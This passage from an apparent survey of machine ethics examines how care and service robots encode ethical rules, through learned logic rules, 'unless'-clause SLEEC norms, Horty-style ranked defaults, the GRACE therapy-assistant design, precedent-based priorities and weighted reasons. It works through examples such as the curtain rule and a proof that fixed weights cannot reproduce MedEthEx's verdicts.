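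Each of their examples describes a single reply to a customer using yes-or-no facts rather than scores, and labels it as unethical or not. The learned rules are written in answer set programming, a logical language in which a rule's condition can hold simply because nothing indicates otherwise. They chose this language because ethical rules normally have exceptions.

In one scenario a customer asks about a product, and the employee mentions that it is environmentally friendly, which has nothing to do with the question. Dyoub and colleagues regard this as a breach of honesty, because the employee is using a sensitive slogan to attract the customer. From five example replies, four of which were placeholders with names such as "xxx", the program learned that a reply is unethical if it contains a sensitive slogan that is not relevant. This rule is much easier to read than "beneficence ≥ 3 and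 autonomy ≥ –2", but the examples don't establish it. The slogan was both sensitive and irrelevant in all three unethical replies and neither in the two acceptable ones, so a rule that mentioned only sensitivity, or only relevance, would have fitted equally well.

Two further scenarios gave rules against passing a client's information to someone without authorisation and against speaking badly of a competitor. The second rule settles a conflict between duties. A customer asks about a rival's cheaper product, and the employee truthfully replies that the rival uses substandard materials. Dyoub and colleagues judge the reply unethical because it is unprofessional to speak badly of competitors, though the customer might well disagree. The learned rule omits the outweighed duty to be truthful, whereas a table of MedEthEx's differentials would at least record how strongly each duty counted on either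 side.

They doubt that anyone can really grade ethical duties from 2 to –2. They also describe the earlier systems as adding up weighted duties, which is not how MedEthEx's clauses work, but the doubt still applies to its scores. Stating facts in words avoids false precision, but someone still has to judge whether a slogan is "sensitive" or "relevant", and these words are about as open to interpretation as "professional" was in the original code.

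Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi first used a learning program that has to relearn everything whenever a new case arrives, and it slows down badly as examples accumulate. In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019), they switched to one that revises its rule case by case, and applied it to a customer-service chatbot. The first example was a reply that advertised a product as a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence. From this the program learned the rule that every reply is unethical. After a second example, an acceptable reply backed by evidence, it narrowed the rule to claims without supporting evidence. After four cases the rule also covered replies that spread a false belief.

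The fourth case shows how much the learned rule depends on the trainer's labels. The reply exploited the customer's emotions but spread no false belief, and the trainer marked it as acceptable. Yet Dyoub and colleagues list manipulating customers through fear, rage or sadness among the practices that the chatbot should learn to avoid. At that stage the rule had no condition about emotions, which fit the examples but not what the researchers intended.

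### Ethicists' intuitions as data

All these programs treat somebody's moral judgements as correct and look for a rule that reproduces them. Hooker and Kim argue in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* that this is not a way to find out what is right. They say that an intuition is not an argument, and that experiments have found that people's moral intuitions change with morally irrelevant circumstances. They also think it odd to build human intuition into machines when a main reason for building some of them, such as self-driving cars, is that people make mistakes.

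Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, argued that ethicists may have better intuitions than other people. In a passage that Hooker and Kim quote, they wrote that expertise comes from "thinking long and deeply about ethical matters" and that ordinary people are unlikely to be the best judges of dilemmas. Hooker and Kim reply that professional intuitions do not differ significantly from those of ordinary people, but their evidence is indirect. They concede in a footnote that the review they cite examined whether ethicists behave in line with their beliefs, not the quality of their intuitions. Ethicists could judge hypothetical cases very well and still fail to act on their judgments.

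The main reply to the objection comes from Anderson and Anderson, who hold that ethicists agree about many particular cases even when they disagree about theory, and that a machine should not make decisions where they genuinely disagree. They add that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat human beings than on how human beings should treat one another. When two ethicists do disagree, GenEth can help them locate the disagreement, because they have to say whether they see different features in the case, see the same features to different degrees, or give the features different relative importance. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson still recommends abstracting principles from agreed cases, and Susan Leigh Anderson rejects copying ordinary human behaviour because "we can do better".

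Hooker and Kim answer that a machine cannot always decline to choose. A reminder system that does nothing when a patient refuses his medicine has in effect chosen not to notify anyone. This is a fair point about machines that act alone, but it applies less to an adviser such as MedEthEx, which can pass a disputed case back to its user. Ethicists may also agree and be wrong, as most educated people have been about something in every century. Consensus makes a rule less arbitrary, but a rule learned from it will repeat any errors the experts share.

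The other part of the defence is that anyone can check where a rule came from. GenEth links each clause to the cases that support it, so a person who objects to a clause can look up the judgements behind it. In the driving principle, the clause about imminent harm is linked to the speeding trip to the hospital and the person in the road. Anderson and Anderson regard these links as a way to justify decisions by analogy with agreed cases. The links let people inspect the intuitions behind a rule, although they don't show that those intuitions are sound.

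Such an inspection might find a mistake like the one Hooker and Kim see in their main example, the patient who refuses a medicine that would make him slightly more comfortable. They dispute the assumption that notifying the overseer violates his autonomy, because they think an action violates a person's autonomy only if it interferes with something the person plans to do. The patient may prefer that the overseer doesn't know, but this preference isn't a plan, and telling the overseer does not by itself stop him from doing anything. If they are right, nothing in the case counts against notifying, and the agreed verdict is wrong. The mistake would lie in a score that the ethicist entered before the program learned anything, so even a careful reading of the clauses would not reveal it.

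Hooker and Kim would replace intuitions with formal tests of an agent's reasons. One test is whether the agent could still achieve the purpose if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. A thief who steals a watch because it is easy to get away with fails this test, since shops would lock up their watches if everyone did this. But Hooker and Kim still leave it to the human programmer to identify the agent's real reasons and judge what would happen if everyone acted on them.

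## Writing rules with "unless" clauses

The programs described so far learn a rule from judged cases. Another group of researchers, many of them at the University of York, has people write rules in English, which engineers then turn into logic. They call these SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms that the rules should respect. Each rule has a default and may have exceptions that begin with "unless". People already give each other instructions in this form, so these rules ought to be easier to read than a list of lower bounds on duty differentials.

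*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) explains how to produce rules with "unless" clauses. Its example is a robot that helps someone get dressed at home. The robot has cameras, voice recognition and a touch screen, and it can open and close the curtains and call a remote support team.

### From principles to a rule

In the first of the process's five steps, a group lists the principles that matter for a particular robot in its setting. The group should include users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers. Townsend and colleagues start from Ross's seven duties, add principles from law, professional codes and cultural sources, and leave the list unranked. For the dressing robot, they pick out beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and privacy.

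A robot cannot act on "respect autonomy" directly, so in the second step the group looks for proxies, actions the robot can take that stand in for the principle. Asking for the user's assent and following the user's instructions are both proxies for autonomy. The group then matches the proxies to the robot's equipment. Voice recognition, for instance, allows the robot to take instructions. This matching produces simple preliminary rules, such as having the robot tell the user when it cannot find a garment.

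In the third step, the group asks which norms a preliminary rule might damage. In the fourth, it looks for conflicting principles, decides which matters more in this setting, and writes an exception that reflects that decision. In the fifth, it records which principles the exception helps and which it harms, then returns to the third step with the longer rule, because an exception can create new problems. Townsend and colleagues do not expect discussion to settle every disagreement. When it doesn't, they want the group to identify the conflict and agree on a policy for proceeding without resolving it.

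### The curtain rule

One preliminary rule is that the robot should open the curtains when the user tells it to. This respects the user's autonomy, but someone outside may see a user who is getting dressed. The group judges privacy more important here and adds an exception for a user who is undressed. Then it examines the longer rule and finds another problem. A user whose instruction the robot refuses may become highly distressed, which is a psychological harm, so the group adds an exception to the exception:

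When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them,

- unless the user is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and explains why,
- unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate this into three separate conditionals:

1. If the user asks and is dressed, open the curtains.
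2. If the user asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed, keep the curtains closed and explain why.
3. If the user asks, is undressed and is highly distressed, open the curtains.

Exactly one of these applies whenever the user asks. If the user does not ask, the rule requires nothing.

| User who asks | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| dressed, not highly distressed | open | autonomy |
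| dressed, highly distressed | open | autonomy |
| undressed, not highly distressed | keep closed and explain | privacy |
| undressed, highly distressed | open | avoiding psychological harm |

A shorter rule gives the same four verdicts: open the curtains on request if the user is dressed or highly distressed, and otherwise keep them closed and explain why. However, it does not show that distress matters only because it overrides privacy. The longer wording shows which considerations override which, and someone needs to know this to argue with the rule.

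The last exception is open to dispute, because under it the robot exposes an undressed person to the street when that person may be unable to judge whether they want this. Townsend and colleagues record the exception as a gain for autonomy and psychological health and a loss for privacy, and they leave such trade-offs to the people consulted. A critic can point to the exact clause and propose deleting it without working out how the deletion would affect a set of numerical bounds.

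### What "unless" means

An engineer who turns the rule into logic has to decide what "unless" means. Troquard and colleagues take "A unless B" to mean only that if B is false, A is true. The reading "A if and only if not B" is also tempting, but it adds a claim they do not accept, that if B is true, A is false.

Troquard and colleagues use the example "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". Most listeners will conclude that Ana stays away if she is in Rome, but the speaker can add without contradiction that she may still attend remotely from there. The philosopher Paul Grice used this kind of cancellation as a test. If a speaker can withdraw a conclusion without contradiction, the conclusion is an implication of the conversation and not part of what the words mean. The speaker cannot so easily add that Ana might also skip the meeting when she is not in Rome, because that would take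 back the original statement. Troquard and colleagues therefore define "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", as the logician W. V. O. Quine did.

The curtain rule depends on this definition. If "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" already meant that the curtains must stay closed for every undressed user, the exception for distress would contradict it. On the weaker reading, the rule for undressed users comes only from the clause after "in which case". "A unless B, in which case C" means "if not B, then A, and if B, then C".

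The weaker reading makes "A unless B" equivalent to "A or B", so the two halves can change places. Troquard and colleagues acknowledge the odd consequence that "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" has the same logical content as "the user is undressed unless the robot opens the curtains". Adding "in which case" removes this symmetry.

Some SLEEC rules include an exception without specifying what to do when it applies. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that must start dressing the user within ten minutes of a request, unless the curtains are open. Many people would take this to forbid dressing the user in front of open curtains. Formally, the exception only cancels the ten-minute deadline, so a robot that went ahead with the curtains open would not break the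 rule. A lawyer or carer who approved the English sentence might wrongly believe that it protected the user's privacy.

### Nested rules and separate statements

Troquard and colleagues give a method for translating a rule of any length. Call the triggering condition C0, the default response O0, the exceptions C1 to Cn, and their responses O1 to On. Each response gets its own statement. O0 is required when C0 is true and C1 is false, and O1 is required when C0 and C1 are true and C2 is false. Each later response before the last is likewise required when all the conditions up to its own are true and the next exception is false. The last response, On, has no exception after it, so it is required when all the conditions from C0 to Cn are true.

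The nested rule contains each condition once, so a rule with n exceptions has n + 1 conditions. The separate statements repeat conditions. The statement for O0 has two conditions, the one for O1 has three, and each later statement has one more until the count reaches n + 1. The final statement, in which every exception holds, also has n + 1.

The curtain rule has two exceptions, so the nested version names 3 conditions and the separate statements name 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. With ten exceptions, the nested version names 11. The separate statements name 2 + 3 + … + 11 = 65, plus 11 for the final statement, which makes 76. In general the total is (n² + 5n + 2)/2, so doubling the number of exceptions eventually makes the separate version about four times as long. (Troquard and colleagues also prove that working out what follows from many such rules is computationally hard in the worst case.)

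The nested version is shorter, but parts of it are misleading on their own. Someone who reads only "when the user asks, open the curtains" has a false idea of what the robot will do. Each separate statement is true by itself, so a carer who wants to know what happens to an undressed and distressed user can find the relevant line and ignore the others. The separate statements also go directly into disjunctive normal form. The robot opens the curtains if:

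(asks AND dressed) OR (asks AND undressed AND highly distressed)

Long chains of exceptions seem to be rare so far. Feng and colleagues collected 233 rules for nine systems, which by their counts contain 111 exceptions, fewer than one for every two rules. Even the dressing robot, which has the most, has only 39 exceptions in 31 rules. But most of the nine systems were designs or prototypes, and rules may gain exceptions once a system is in use.

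### The order of the exceptions

The indented layout of the curtain rule can be read in two ways. Under the translation above, an exception can apply only if all the exceptions before it apply too. Feng and colleagues bracket the same words differently, so that the last exception whose condition is true decides the verdict, whether or not the earlier ones hold. Troquard and colleagues mention this alternative in a footnote. Both readings give the same verdicts for the curtain rule.

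The two readings give different results once someone extends the rule. Townsend and colleagues suggest a further exception, which they did not write into the rule: at night, with the lights off, the robot could open the curtains without violating the user's privacy. Suppose an engineer adds this exception at the end of the rule, and an undressed user who is not distressed asks for the curtains to be opened in the dark. If the last true exception wins, the robot opens them. On the nested reading, it keeps them closed, because the new exception applies only if the earlier exception for distress holds, and here it does not.

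Moving the new exception earlier in the rule does not help on the nested reading. If it comes between the other two, the robot reaches the exception for distress only when the lights are off, so it would refuse a highly distressed, undressed user when the lights are on. If it comes first, the robot reaches the exception for undressed users only when the lights are off, so it would open the curtains on an undressed user when the lights are on. The engineer has to rewrite an existing exception, for example as "unless the user is highly distressed or it is night and the lights are off".

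All of these versions are ordinary English, and the wording doesn't show which reading the software uses. A layperson could understand every phrase and still predict the wrong verdict.

### Searching for conflicts

Rules that seem sensible one at a time can clash when a robot has to follow them together. To find such clashes automatically, researchers write SLEEC rules in a restricted language close to English, with the pattern "when … then … within … unless …". In an example from Feng and colleagues, one rule requires the robot to call support within 10 minutes of a user falling, and another requires it to leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. A robot that obeys both rules cannot stay with a fallen user for half an hour, though a carer might want it to.

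Their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the rules into logic and searches for several kinds of fault. Two rules may conflict, or one may be redundant because others already guarantee everything it requires. A set of rules may be too restrictive, preventing something the system is supposed to do, or insufficient, allowing something it should not do. For these last two checks, people must first state what the system should or should not do.

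Eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist and engineers, wrote the rules for the nine systems and reviewed them by hand. The tool then found 20 conflicts, 8 redundant rules, 2 cases of excessive restriction and 38 unwanted behaviours that the rules failed to prevent. It also flagged 6 concerns that the group dismissed. The tool took less than a minute per system.

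These results are good evidence that careful reading is not enough. Each conflict involved two or three rules and arose only when two or three of the 20 to 33 facts the system measured had particular values, so reading the rules one at a time would not reveal it. The participants said the tool's explanations helped them understand and fix the faults. However, they were all co-authors of the paper examining their own rules, and there was no control group.

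Fixing the faults also made the rule sets longer. Across the nine systems, the participants added 52 rules and deleted 9. The revised rule sets were more consistent and covered more cases, but anyone checking them had more to read.

### The person on the floor

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such faults with a robot that supports a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. If the robot finds the user on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the user does not assent, in which case it must not call in that time. Another rule requires it to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm.

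If the user refuses help and a smoke alarm goes off shortly afterwards, the robot cannot obey both rules. Calinescu and colleagues propose shortening the ban on calling to one minute, which always leaves time to respond to the alarm. This solves the conflict, but it also protects every fallen user's refusal of help for one minute instead of four, even when there is no smoke, and they do not discuss this drawback. An exception for smoke alarms would have kept the longer protection but made the rule more wordy.

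The other fault is worse because the original rule forbids the robot from calling for help when the user is lying unconscious on the floor and cannot assent. The rule mistakenly treats the absence of a yes as a no, though it reads like a reasonable way to respect people's wishes. The corrected rule bans the call only if the user is responsive and does not assent. The robot therefore needs a new way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the user answers.

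Yet Calinescu and colleagues write that the robot will enforce the corrected rule by preventing a call unless the user assents. Taken literally, this brings back the original fault, because an unconscious user does not assent. The formal rule is right, but the English summary misstates it, even though the paper is by specialists and is about this very mistake.

A related toolkit, SLEEC-TK, compares rules in pairs to find conflicts and redundancies. It can also check a model of the robot's behaviour for violations of the rules. In one example, engineers have designed the robot to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The toolkit produces a sequence of events in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal, and more than four minutes pass before the robot calls for help.

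### Degrees of distress and help from language models

Several recent projects try to make SLEEC rules easier to apply. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) is about enforcing them while a system runs. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) represents them in fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. This suits a condition such as "highly distressed", because distress comes in degrees while the curtain rule needs a yes or a no. But a reader would then also have to know how the system combines the degrees.

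Other work focuses on the people who write the rules. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes an improved interface and clearer diagnoses for the tool, and four people from different disciplines tried it out. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a large language model to explain in ordinary English where rules are inconsistent, which should help ethicists and lawyers who cannot read a checking program's output. The program's findings follow strictly from the rules, but the language model's explanation may be wrong, so someone still has to compare the two before changing a rule.

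Language models can also draft rules. Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano (2026), in *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*, tried this with driving rules rather than SLEEC rules. They gave GPT-4o mini a goal, such as merging into heavy traffic, and a list of legal and safety principles. The model proposed eight conditions for a successful merge, combined overlapping ones until four remained, judged which were necessary, and translated conditions into logic.

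The English conditions are sensible: the driver is in control and aware of the traffic, the speed is safe and lawful, there is enough distance from other vehicles, and traffic conditions allow the merge. The model's judgements about them are less reliable. Taking each condition separately, it classified only the first two as necessary. When it removed conditions from the full set one at a time, it classified the merge as impossible if any one of the four was missing. Rehan and colleagues take this as a sign that conditions interact, but a condition is necessary if the merge is impossible without it, so the two sets of answers conflict.

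The translations lose a lot of meaning too. "Driver maintains control of the vehicle" became a rule that there will be no collision if the distances in front and behind are safe and the vehicle does not change lanes. But a driver can lose control without changing lanes, and the rule would not apply to merging, which normally requires a lane change. The condition about sufficient distance became a rule that distances are safe if traffic is not dense, which gives no way to judge them in heavy traffic. The logic is different enough from the English that an ethicist's approval of the English would not extend to it.

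This test covered two scenarios and used a small model from 2024, so it is weak evidence about what current models can do. Rehan and colleagues also describe a verification stage that would check the drafted rules for contradictions and safety, but their experiment did not test it. Such checks could catch contradictory rules but could miss a consistent rule that is irrelevant to merging, unless someone had specified what the rules must achieve.

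### Exceptions that nobody foresaw

MedEthEx can give a verdict in every case it recognises because its scales allow only 18 cases. A home has no such list, so whoever writes a SLEEC rule has to think of each exception in advance. Townsend and colleagues accept that nobody can be sure of having found them all. Following the philosopher John Horty, they add that a principle with every possible exception built in would be too long for anyone to learn or use. They advise stopping when another round of discussion would not increase confidence in the rule. Calinescu and colleagues still list the lack of a formal criterion for stopping as an open problem.

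A missing exception is also harder to notice than a bad one. Another of Townsend and colleagues' rules requires the robot to close the curtains when it dresses the user, unless the user is on the third floor or above, presumably because nobody in the street can see in. A reader who dislikes this exception can object to it at once, but may overlook that some third-floor windows face another block of flats, because the rule doesn't mention them.

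## Ranking and weighing reasons

A rule made of "unless" clauses lists the considerations that matter, and the placement of the clauses determines which consideration wins. An engineer who puts a new exception in the wrong place can therefore change how the others work. Some researchers separate the considerations from their priority by writing each one as a short rule, then ranking the rules or giving them numerical weights. A ranking shows which consideration beats another, but not by how much. With weights, a program adds up the numbers on each side and compares the totals.

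### Horty's theory of defaults

The best-known theory of ranked reasons comes from the philosopher John Horty. *Reasons as Defaults* (Horty, 2007) models reasons with defaults, which are rules that normally hold but give way to exceptions or to higher-priority rules. The theory consists of a set of facts, a set of defaults, and an order of priority among the defaults. This order may leave some defaults unranked relative to each other.

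Ross's example of the promise fits this pattern. The facts are that a woman has promised to meet a friend, an accident has injured several people, and she cannot both meet the friend and help the injured. One default leads from the promise to meeting the friend. Another, with higher priority, leads from the injuries to helping.

Drawing a conclusion means finding an acceptable set of defaults to act on. A default belongs in the set if it passes three tests:

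- Its condition is true, given the facts and the conclusions of the defaults in the set.
- Its conclusion does not contradict those facts and conclusions.
- No default of higher priority has a true condition and a contrary conclusion.

The set is acceptable if it contains exactly the defaults that pass the tests. Here both defaults have true conditions, but the one about the promise fails the third test, so the woman should help. Her promise still counts as a reason because the condition of its default is true, which matches Ross's view that an outweighed duty remains real.

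Without a ranking, the theory may not give a single answer. In a standard example, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Richard Nixon was both. If neither default outranks the other, there are two acceptable sets, one supporting the conclusion that Nixon was a pacifist and one that he was not. Whoever builds a system on the theory has to decide separately what the system should do in such a case.

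Horty also allows a fact to cancel a reason instead of outweighing it. This would help with the dressing robot's curtains. One default is to open them on request, a stronger one is to keep them closed if the user is undressed, and the strongest is to open them if the user is highly distressed. At night with the lights off, nobody can see in, so being undressed is no longer a reason to keep them closed. An engineer can add a line that cancels the privacy default in the dark without changing the other defaults. The nested "unless" rule gave wrong results wherever the engineer put that exception.

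In a review of Horty's later book *Reasons as Defaults*, Thomason (2012) writes that the logic is fairly simple to state if one postpones the complications. One complication Horty discusses is that the ranking may itself depend on further defaults, so privacy might outrank a patient's wishes in one setting but not in another. A reader then has to work out the ranking before applying it.

### GRACE and the therapy assistant

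Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, use Horty's theory in GRACE, a design that keeps an AI agent's moral reasoning apart from the pursuit of its goals. A part called the moral module contains the defaults and priorities, and works out from them which types of action are permissible. The paper's example is an imaginary therapy assistant that runs on a large language model. It starts with two defaults:

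- Privacy: protect any sensitive information about the patient.
- Wishes: follow any wish that the patient explicitly expresses.

Wishes rank above privacy.

A depressed patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is sensitive information and he hasn't said what he wants, so only the privacy default applies. The module permits only actions that protect his location. An effective call to emergency services would reveal it, so the assistant does nothing.

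A moral adviser, who might be a human overseer or a committee of experts, objects. The feedback has a fixed form: what the assistant did, what it should have done, and why. In this case it did nothing, and it should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The module has no default to that effect, so it adds one:

- Reporting: report any foreseeable risk of harm.

The module ranks the new default above every default that applied in the criticised case. Privacy was the only one that applied, so reporting now outranks privacy, and given the same message, the assistant would be allowed to call for help.

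Now suppose the patient sends the message again and adds a request not to intervene. All three defaults apply. Reporting outranks privacy, but reporting and respecting the patient's wishes are not ranked against each other, and the assistant cannot do both. The module therefore permits either and leaves the choice to the rest of the system. The readable part of the design does not settle the most serious question in the example, which is whether to let a patient hurt himself because he asked not to be stopped. The gap is easy to find, though, because anyone who lists the three defaults can see which pair is unranked.

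Another, less obvious gap concerns privacy. The module's final list permits two types of action, following the wish and reporting the risk. It omits protecting the patient's location because reporting outranks privacy. If the assistant follows the wish and makes no report, it has no reason to give up the patient's privacy, but the list would still allow it to reveal his location to someone who had no intention of helping.

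The adviser could settle the open question by objecting again, and the same procedure would then rank reporting above wishes as well as privacy. This ranking would apply in general, regardless of how serious or imminent the harm is. If a patient mentioned that he had started smoking again and asked the assistant to tell nobody, the assistant would have to report him, because he had also described a foreseeable harm. To avoid this, the adviser would need a narrower default, perhaps one limited to serious and imminent harm, and probably further defaults for the harms it left out.

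Oddly, the procedure for learning priorities can also let an unrelated request determine whether the assistant may respect a later one. Suppose the patient's first message had included a request not to talk about his family, the sort of wish Jahn and colleagues have in mind. The wishes default would have applied, so the adviser's feedback would have ranked reporting above wishes too, even though the request had nothing to do with the emergency. The second message would then have required a report, despite the patient's request not to intervene.

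Jahn and colleagues argue that explicit reasons let people understand, contest and refine a system's behaviour. The example shows how an objection can become a new line in the rule. The researchers still plan to study whether real overseers would give feedback that produces a sensible ranking.

### Rankings from precedent

Ilaria Canavotto and Horty proposed in 2022 that a machine could learn its priorities from decided cases, much as courts build on precedent. Canavotto (2023), in *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, describes this as a hybrid approach to acquiring and representing norms. Thoelke (2024), in *Towards a generalized Reason model*, explains that a hybrid is attractive because writing logical norms by hand, as people typically do, and extracting norms from data with machine learning each lack something, such as scalability or transparency.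 A ranking built from precedents could grow case by case and remain readable.

A precedent consists of the facts of a case, the outcome, and the rule that the decision-maker gave for it. Under Canavotto's definition, a precedent ranks a set of reasons for the winning side above a set for the losing side if the first includes every reason cited in the rule and the second includes only reasons present in the case. The reasons cited in the rule would therefore also have won with extra support or against fewer opposing reasons. Later decisions may extend this ranking but must not contradict it.

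Suppose a committee decides that a therapist should report a patient's plan to seriously harm himself, even though he spoke in confidence and asked that no one intervene. The committee gives the serious harm as its reason. Later committees must then rank serious harm above the patient's wish, the confidence, and the two together. But if reporting a later patient's plan would also reveal that patient's address to a violent former partner, the committee may decide either way, because the first case did not involve that reason.

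Ranking two reasons as a combined unit improves on GRACE, which only ranks individual defaults against each other. A ranking of individual defaults does not determine whether two weaker reasons can together outweigh a stronger one.

How many cases a precedent settles depends on which reasons the decision-maker cites, as MedEthEx's four training cases show if they are treated as precedents. The antibiotic case settles all nine cases in which the refusal is fully autonomous, since none of them has more at stake. The case of the rumours settles the two in which the patient faces no harm and would lose at most a small benefit. The facial surgery and chemotherapy cases settle five more. Two cases remain unsettled, in which the refusal is less than fully autonomous and the patient faces harm but would lose no benefit.

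Anderson and colleagues give two reasons why the doctor should challenge the man who denies his cancer. He would be harmed by dying sooner, and he would lose the chance of a somewhat longer life. A precedent that rests on both reasons does not settle the last two cases, which involve only harm. It would cover them if harm alone were the reason to challenge him. MedEthEx's verdicts on these two cases therefore result from the program keeping its bounds low, not from the judged cases.

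Precedents can also concern the steps between the facts and a verdict, such as whether a patient's refusal counts as autonomous. Trevor Bench-Capon, who works on legal reasoning, argues that these intermediate factors have no role in how precedents constrain later decisions. Canavotto and Horty disagree in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*.

### A proof about fixed weights

Weights handle combinations of reasons directly, because several small numbers can add up to more than a large one. Anderson and colleagues nevertheless rejected simple weights for MedEthEx, and we can prove from the scores they used that they were right to do so.

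Let n, b and a be the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Multiply each duty differential by its weight and add up the results. The right action wins if the total is positive, so each training case sets a condition on the weights:

| Patient refuses | Total for the right action | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| antibiotic | –4n – 4b + 3a | 3a > 4(n + b) |
| medicine for symptoms | –2b + 2a | a > b |
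| chemotherapy | 2n + 2b – 2a | n + b > a |
| facial surgery | 4b – 2a | b > a/2 |

The chemotherapy case requires n + b > a, so 4(n + b) > 4a. Combined with the antibiotic case, this gives 3a > 4(n + b) > 4a, so a must be negative. The medicine and facial surgery cases give a > b > a/2, so a must be positive. Since a can't be both, no fixed weights reproduce the four verdicts.

The conflict between the antibiotic and chemotherapy cases can also be explained without algebra. In the chemotherapy case, some harm and some benefit together outweigh two points of autonomy, so twice as much harm and benefit must outweigh four points. In the antibiotic case, the harm and benefit are twice as great, but only three points of autonomy are supposed to outweigh them. The two judgments are consistent only if respect for autonomy counts as a bad thing, which the other two cases rule out.

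### Changing the scale

The proof assumes that accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores +2 for autonomy, a number set only by the scoring scheme. If the score were +6 and all the others stayed the same, the autonomy differential for such a refusal would rise from 3 to 7, and weights of 1.1 for nonmaleficence, 0.6 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy would give the right verdict in all 18 cases.

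If the refusal is less than fully autonomous, the total in favour of accepting it starts at 2. Each level of harm subtracts 2.2 and each level of lost benefit subtracts 1.2:

| | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Great benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 2.0 | 0.8 | –0.4 |
| Some harm | –0.2 | –1.4 | –2.6 |
| Severe harm | –2.4 | –3.6 | –4.8 |

The worker should accept the refusal in the two cases with a positive total and try again in the other seven. Full autonomy adds 5 to every total, which makes all nine positive. The lowest is the antibiotic case, at 0.2.

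Any score above +5 for a fully autonomous refusal would work. Some harm alone must outweigh a refusal that is not fully autonomous, so n > a. A great benefit alone must also outweigh such a refusal, so b > a/2. Severe harm and a great benefit together count for 4n + 4b, which is therefore more than 6a. A fully autonomous refusal can outweigh them only if its differential is above 6, which means a score above +5.

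So the weights failed partly because of the scale. The original scores put a fully autonomous refusal one point above any other refusal, while the ethicists treated full autonomy as decisive. MedEthEx's clauses avoid this problem because a lower bound depends only on the order of the scores, not on the distances between them. The same four clauses give the same verdicts when +2 is replaced with +6.

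With the new weights, 1.1 for harm and 1 for autonomy, a fully autonomous refusal wins in all nine cases that involve one, however severe the harm. It wins because of the judgement built into the 6. A person who looked only at the weights would miss that judgement and might conclude that preventing harm matters slightly more than autonomy.

### Whether reasons add up

A weighted sum also assumes that reasons add up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, philosophers universally reject the view that reasons always do. Heat and rain may each be a reason not to go for a run, but together they can be a weaker reason than either alone, because the rain makes the heat more bearable. A common reply is that heat and rain matter only because they make running miserable, so we should weigh the misery instead.

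Overlapping reasons cause a different problem. That a shot would cause pain and that it would cause severe pain are both reasons not to fire, but adding them counts some of the pain twice. The philosopher Chris Tucker defends a restricted view on which only fundamental reasons that do not overlap always add up. (Whether precise numbers fit moral reasons at all, and whether a reason keeps its weight from one case to the next, are also disputed questions.)

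MedEthEx's scores seem to overlap in this way. For the man who refuses chemotherapy, dying sooner counts as a harm and missing a somewhat longer life counts as a lost benefit, though both describe the same few months. With the weights above, the sum subtracts 2.2 for the harm and 1.2 for the lost benefit. The verdict would be the same without the 1.2, but in a closer case the double counting could change it. The clause about harm avoids this problem because it doesn't add scores together.

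Weighing can also remove guarantees that a ranking would give. In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) imagine a hospital robot with a limited battery. When a patient calls, the robot cannot determine whether the patient wants a glass of water or needs resuscitation. If it could, it could follow the highest-ranking principle that applied. Since it can't, they multiply the importance of each principle by the probability that the principle applies, and add up the results for each option.

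As an invented example, suppose that saving a life has an importance of 100 and a 5% chance of being at stake, while saving the battery for later has an importance of 10 and a 95% chance. Answering the call scores 5 and recharging scores 9.5, so the robot goes to recharge. Baum and colleagues also add each option's usefulness for the robot's ordinary goals, which can shift the scores further. They acknowledge that nobody could then verify that the robot will attempt a rescue whenever there is any chance of success.

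An infinite weight for saving a life would restore that guarantee, but then even a tiny chance of an emergency would override everything else, and the robot might never recharge while anyone was calling. Baum and colleagues think weighing is right in many settings, but for very dangerous systems, such as autonomous weapons, they want strict rules that no sum of weights can override.

### Estimating weights from cases

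Someone still has to choose the numerical weights. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) uses a program to estimate them from cases with known answers. In its model, each reason for or against an option has a default weight, and other facts can strengthen, weaken or cancel that reason.

The paper's example is a man deciding whether to eat a piece of cake or give it to his hungry niece. He has promised his mother that he will eat it. That promise and his own pleasure are reasons to eat the cake, each with a weight of 2. The niece's hunger (3) and her pleasure (2) are reasons to give it to her, but she stole a toy from another child that day, which is a reason against rewarding her (3). Eating the cake scores 2 + 2 = 4 and giving it away scores 3 + 2 – 3 = 2, so he should eat it.

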